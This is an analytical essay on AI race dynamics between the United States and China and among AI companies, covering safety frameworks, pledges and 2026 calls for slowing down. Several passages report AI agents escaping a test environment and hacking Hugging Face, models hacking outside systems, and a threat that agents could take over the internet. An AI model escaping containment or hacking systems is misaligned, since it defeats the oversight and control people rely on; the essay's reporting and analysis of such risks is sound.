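Technology companies had promoted this argument for years, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a state bill requiring safety tests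 would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement saying "America Must Win the AI War".

Companies have used the goal of beating China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants strict controls on chip exports so that China falls behind, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. This suggests that the goal is little help to a government choosing a policy. The companies could still be right about China even if they profit from their warnings.

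### The case for the race

Supporters expect the leader to gain a lasting advantage. The Action Plan predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economically and militarily. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in a widely read 2024 essay, predicting that superintelligence will bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). Donald Trump, who played down calls for a slowdown in September 2026, has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

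They also fear what an authoritarian government would do with a lead. Vice President JD Vance has warned that Americans who pause for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under China's control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and then offer authoritarian countries a share of its benefits if they become democratic. Politicians in both parties share the worry. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has said that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere".

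The economic part of this case has good historical support, some of it in Scharre's article. In 1790 China produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods and Europe about a quarter. By 1900, after industrialisation, Europe's share was 62% and China's 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. Countries that adopted the new technology late suffered greatly as a result. But these gains came from spreading machines through an economy over decades, so they are weak evidence of how valuable it is to have the best AI model for a few months.

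### Is there a finish line?

Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the comparison with the space race fails because AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing, so competition will continue. In their view, a country could "win" permanently in military terms only by using a temporary lead to conquer or permanently disable its rival, and politicians who want that should say so.

They add that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up may help its rivals speed up too. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Developers can also train a model on a rival's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has reported such campaigns by three Chinese companies,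 involving over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

By early 2025, measured gaps between the best American and Chinese models had become small. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, the American lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Users' preferences are a poor guide to military value, however, and there is no agreed way to say who is ahead. *AI and Arms Races*, from the think tank CEPA, points out that a careful choice of statistics can support almost any story.

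Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have stayed out of rivals' reach for decades, because they depend on factories and practical know-how that others can't easily copy. But they think AI spreads more easily, which is true of its methods but much less true of the chips and data centres needed to use them at scale.

Their argument is weaker if AI can speed up its own development, because a lead of a few months might then grow before a rival could catch up. They doubt that this acceleration would last, since research usually brings diminishing returns, and hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) suggests that the early stages of such a cycle may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers.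 The finish-line objection is therefore strong against the idea of permanently winning a market, but much less certain when applied to superintelligence.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They worried that competition would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or would increase the risk of conflict, and they looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI.

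*Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy published in Cambridge in June 2026, takes up the idea that talk of an arms race can be self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the collection, accepts that countries will compete over AI, but she thinks that calling this an arms race encourages nationalism and gives middle-sized powers such as Britain a smaller role. The historian of war Lawrence Freedman shows how states can become locked into competitions driven as much by domestic pressure as by real geopolitical need.

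Countries have built up against an exaggerated threat before, as in the missile gap. Belfield and a co-author (2022), in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, make the same point about the nuclear competition. There is little direct evidence about AI, though. The best example in Transformer's account is a single remark from a conference in Shanghai in 2025, held just as the United States released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said, plausibly, that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

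The objection also creates a problem for critics who say that the race isn't real. If American talk of a race leads China to speed up, the race becomes real, and a government that then declines to take part may fall behind. The objection is therefore a good reason to be careful with words early on, but it is much less useful once both sides are hurrying.

### The added risks of racing to superintelligence

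Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because a rival could keep up with gradual progress, and that it would have to overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed state that believed a rival was about to gain such an advantage would have good reason to attack the rival's project before it was finished. Developers are also most likely to lose control of a system when progress is sudden, and this system could, by assumption, defeat a superpower's armed forces. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country.

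Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments are in a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that neither races and races only because it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. A reliable way for governments to check on each other could therefore be enough to stop them from racing.

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers for a country that races: its rival may win, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a preventive war. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race, and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that much of the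 world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where tensions are high.

Aschenbrenner's answer to the danger of losing control is a healthy lead, which he writes "gives us room to maneuver" because the leader can use part of it to work on safety. The 2013 model gives this some support, since a bigger lead there allows more precautions if all capabilities are known. But a country only a few months ahead would lose its lead if it took the six-month delay in Bostrom's example. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan depends on China not attacking first, and on the American government choosing to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would.

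### Is China racing for the same thing?

On the public evidence, China's government is mainly trying to put AI to work across industry, although much of this argument assumes that both countries want to reach superintelligence first. The government's most comprehensive plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about industrial use and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state has made no concerted effort to pool computing power, as a serious national project would need to. By Abiri's figures, private investment in AI in 2024 was $9.3 billion in China and $109 billion in the United States.

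Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called AI "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public, and Abiri notes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions because its internal debates are closed. The sceptical sources also overlap, since Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work too.

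Washington's aims are mixed as well. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined winning as the world running on American technology, which is an export goal. The US and Chinese governments are clearly competing over chips, adoption and influence. No one has proven that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence, though outsiders might not notice if it started.

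### Deregulation between states

Fear of losing the race has already become an argument against domestic regulation. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has secured its lead. This makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules would slow developers down substantially, and the extra speed adds more security than loosely regulated AI takes away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, and his main evidence against the first is the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models.

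In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, and the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that May, though it did not become law. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. In China, the final rules on generative AI of July 2023 dropped the draft's general licensing requirement. Abiri calls the result "mutually assured deregulation", in which each country's attempt to get ahead leaves all of them less safe.

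This makes the "race to the bottom" about governments and their laws again, as it was for Brandeis and Cary. The motive is partly new, since New York feared losing companies and Washington mostly fears losing to China. But governments still face the older threat that companies will leave. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its rules were too strict, and Anthropic told the American government in 2025 that an energy shortage could force developers to move abroad.

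Abiri shows that politicians use the argument, but has less evidence that governments are cutting rules in response to each other. China relaxed its draft rules in July 2023, before any American deregulation, and Biden's executive order added safety requirements that October. China also kept its content rules, security assessments and filing requirements for algorithms. Abiri doesn't estimate how governments respond to each other's rules, as Davies and Vadlamannati did for labour standards, and such an estimate would be needed to establish a race.

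Countries have not agreed on a common minimum for AI like the one Cary wanted for company law. By Abiri's count, the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, issued at an international summit on AI safety in Britain in 2023, is to meet again.

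## The race between AI companies, 2022 to 2026

By the time governments met at Bletchley, AI companies had been racing one another in public for almost a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within three months, journalists were using "AI arms race" to describe competition over chatbots and search engines. The 2015 letter had used the phrase for autonomous weapons.

Kevin Roose's New York Times article *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, published on 3 February 2023, reported that OpenAI had prepared ChatGPT for release in about two weeks, partly because its executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. On 6 February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, launched a version of its search engine Bing that ran on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted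 people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google. TIME's cover story that month was titled *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything*.

None of this was an arms race in Huntington's sense, but the companies were hurrying, and mistakes were expensive. On 8 February Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after an advertisement for Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope. Some of the fall probably reflected fear that Google was behind, but investors were also reacting to a careless launch, much as Winter would have predicted. They could do so because any astronomer could check the answer. It is much harder for outsiders to check how well a company has tested a model.

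### The call for a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter describing AI developers as "locked in an out-of-control race". The signatories asked all of them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to cover every major developer and be verifiable by outsiders, with governments imposing one if the companies didn't act quickly. No major developer paused, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, incorporated a new AI company the same month.

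Dario Amodei now wants the industry to slow down, but he still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that developers would have had no good use for the time, because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. In his view, using them to study the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about technical research, but the signatories also wanted to use the six months to agree on shared safety rules with outside auditors, which is close to what Amodei proposed three years later.

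### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, believing that a careful company among the leading developers could change how the others behave. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". As Amodei explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the term means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using "market-like forces" to get rivals to adopt it, not building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

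Amodei's main example is recruitment. Some people take a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail", and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Job candidates pick the winner here, and they know far more about safety practices than most customers do, so the mechanism is plausible. But the evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of how much recruits care about it.

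Published safety frameworks are the best-known practice that spread among AI companies. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how capable a model is, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

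The order of events fits Amodei's argument, but rivals had other reasons to adopt safety frameworks. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and the evaluation group now called METR had been promoting such frameworks. California has since passed a law requiring large developers to have them. Frameworks might therefore have spread without Anthropic, though perhaps more slowly. They are also fairly easy to copy, since a company can publish one without delaying a product. It would be stronger evidence for Amodei's argument if rivals copied a practice that slows down their own releases.

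### Does Anthropic speed up the race?

Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low and because, as Amodei admits, a company can also influence others from second place.

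Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, made the charge in more detail in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December. He had joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about three months before publishing the letter. He thinks Anthropic accelerated the race by improving the best models itself, by helping Chinese developers who trained on its models' outputs, and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

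Zarkesh is more worried about how the strategy affects people's judgement. Anthropic justifies staying ahead by saying that it can't trust others to lead, which gives its staff a reason to keep thinking badly of their competitors. If they came to see OpenAI as well-meaning, they would find it harder to defend their own speed. He believes this has hampered cooperation between companies and with China. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and then came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

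His letter is useful evidence of attitudes inside the company, but it can't show how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. The history of ChatGPT gives his argument some support. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by the spring of 2022 and held it back from the public, partly to avoid speeding up the field. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's restraint achieved little because OpenAI didn't know about it or didn't trust it.

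Anthropic declined to comment on Zarkesh's letter, according to Business Insider, as cited in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). The closest thing to a defence is Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November. He writes that Anthropic has made many mistakes but has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Zarkesh gives the company "a great deal of credit" for some recent sacrifices, including delaying its next model.

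### What the frameworks say about careless rivals

The frameworks contain some of the best evidence about a race to the bottom, because OpenAI and Anthropic both state in them what they may do if a competitor takes less care.

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and, to "avoid a race to the bottom on safety", keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

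Two companies that both follow that last condition can't undercut each other, since each has to stay above the other. But a single careless company that ignores it could pull both down to just above its own level.

In a similar clause in 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without them, and that it would then press the American government to regulate. Version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause on its own. TIME reported that Anthropic now promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. According to Faisal, version 3.4 took effect in July. In September, The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) still described the pledge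 to halt as gone.

OpenAI's clause depends on how careful its rivals are, while Anthropic's promise to delay depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. When several companies are level, none is clearly the leader, so a promise like Anthropic's binds none of them in the kind of close race that is most dangerous in the 2013 model.

### Did standards fall because of competition?

Anthropic's broken pledge is the clearest documented case of a weakened commitment, and the company gave competition as a reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also mentioned the difficulty of measuring risk and the lack of government action. If Kaplan was right about the company's motives, competition helped to lower a standard. That standard was a promise about future conduct, and its removal doesn't prove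 that Anthropic's released models became less safe. Kaplan was also more worried about rivals' speed than their standards, so this is a better example of racing dynamics than of companies lowering their standards to match each other.

In the best-known case of shortened testing, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, after allowing months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts could be true. A day of automated tests may cover more than a week of manual work did, but some dangerous abilities take people weeks to find, as one GPT-4 tester learned.

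A third report suggests that OpenAI's standards failed, but it does not establish why. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Competition may have been the reason, but managers also ignore warnings in industries with little competition. Nobody seems to have tested AI developers the way Davies and Vadlamannati tested labour standards, and doing so would be difficult with so few companies.

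### Rival leaders call for restraint

Employees of AI companies called for a slowdown before their bosses did. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at the leading companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). That month, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of recklessness.

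Amodei published his first essay on Saturday 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The leaders of three rival companies responded the same day. They signed no joint statement, and Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order of events:

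| Time (US Eastern) | Who | Position | Specific commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up | Outside evaluators inside the company, whatever rivals do |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | "Dario is right" | None reported |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "we need to pace the frontier" | The same kind of evaluators |
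| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct but "the details need working through" | None reported |

In the first of the three steps in Amodei's plan, the evaluators would have the same access as employees, report incidents and check whether a company was keeping its promises. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He noted that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. The third step was an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone could verify it.

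Altman wrote that outside evaluators were "a great idea, and we will do the same", in a post that Wheatley reproduces in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). This is probably the best example of the race to the top, since within hours OpenAI promised to copy a specific practice. The companies were also under heavy political pressure, with members of Congress demanding action before the midterm elections. Evaluators mainly let each company see whether the others are keeping to an agreement, and don't slow anybody down by themselves.

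In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma between the companies, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. This sounds more like the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see between governments, since in a true prisoner's dilemma each company would still gain by racing even if it knew the other would slow down. If the leaders meant what they wrote on 12 September, reliable inspection might be most of what they need.

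There are good reasons to doubt that they'll get that far. Martin points out that shares in AI companies fell after the essay. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that some people also distrust the evaluators because of their close ties to the industry and a shared pool of funders. The communication scholar Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also points out that Amodei is asking for a slower race while running the company that is winning it.

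David Sacks, by then a former White House official, shared this suspicion and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, everyone would know their proposal was a bid for regulation that favoured them. This is a fair challenge to their sincerity, but it ignores the problem they were describing, since a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

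### Trump's answer

Donald Trump objected the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to "keep it that way", as Superville and Tang report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026) reports that in a post soon afterwards he argued that China would gain most from a slowdown, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

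The race between the United States and China became the argument against easing the race between companies. This argument followed naturally from the 2025 Action Plan, and the companies had helped to prepare it by warning Washington about China for years. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He wants to protect that lead with export controls while the government seeks an agreement with Beijing.

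This limit may be too tight for his plan. Amodei hopes that slowing down might give safety researchers "an extra year or two", but DeepSeek released its answer to OpenAI's first reasoning model after only four months. If the lead is still a matter of months, American companies can't gain a year without either much more effective export controls or China's cooperation. Trump's objection is therefore strong against a long slowdown by American companies alone, but much weaker against a short one or against outside inspection, which need not shorten the lead at all.

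The American government then chose self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a modest beginning on Amodei's third step.

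### The first costly steps

On 22 November OpenAI published figures showing how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Companies guard these figures because they show how quickly a developer is improving. OpenAI proposed them as part of a shared framework for safety measurements, and Zarkesh called the release "a true olive branch", offered with no assurance that competitors would do the same. He also acknowledged that OpenAI might favour this measure because it suits the company's competitive position, and that the figures are only a rough guide to the harm a model can do.

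Eight days later Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones (Gangwar, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, 2026). Amodei wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

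Six weeks is a short time, and a company can make up some of it later. But Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, so it took a commercial risk in front of new investors. It also acted before any law or agreement required it to. That at least partly meets Sacks's challenge. It is also the harder test of Amodei's theory, because a rival that copies this practice has to give up time.
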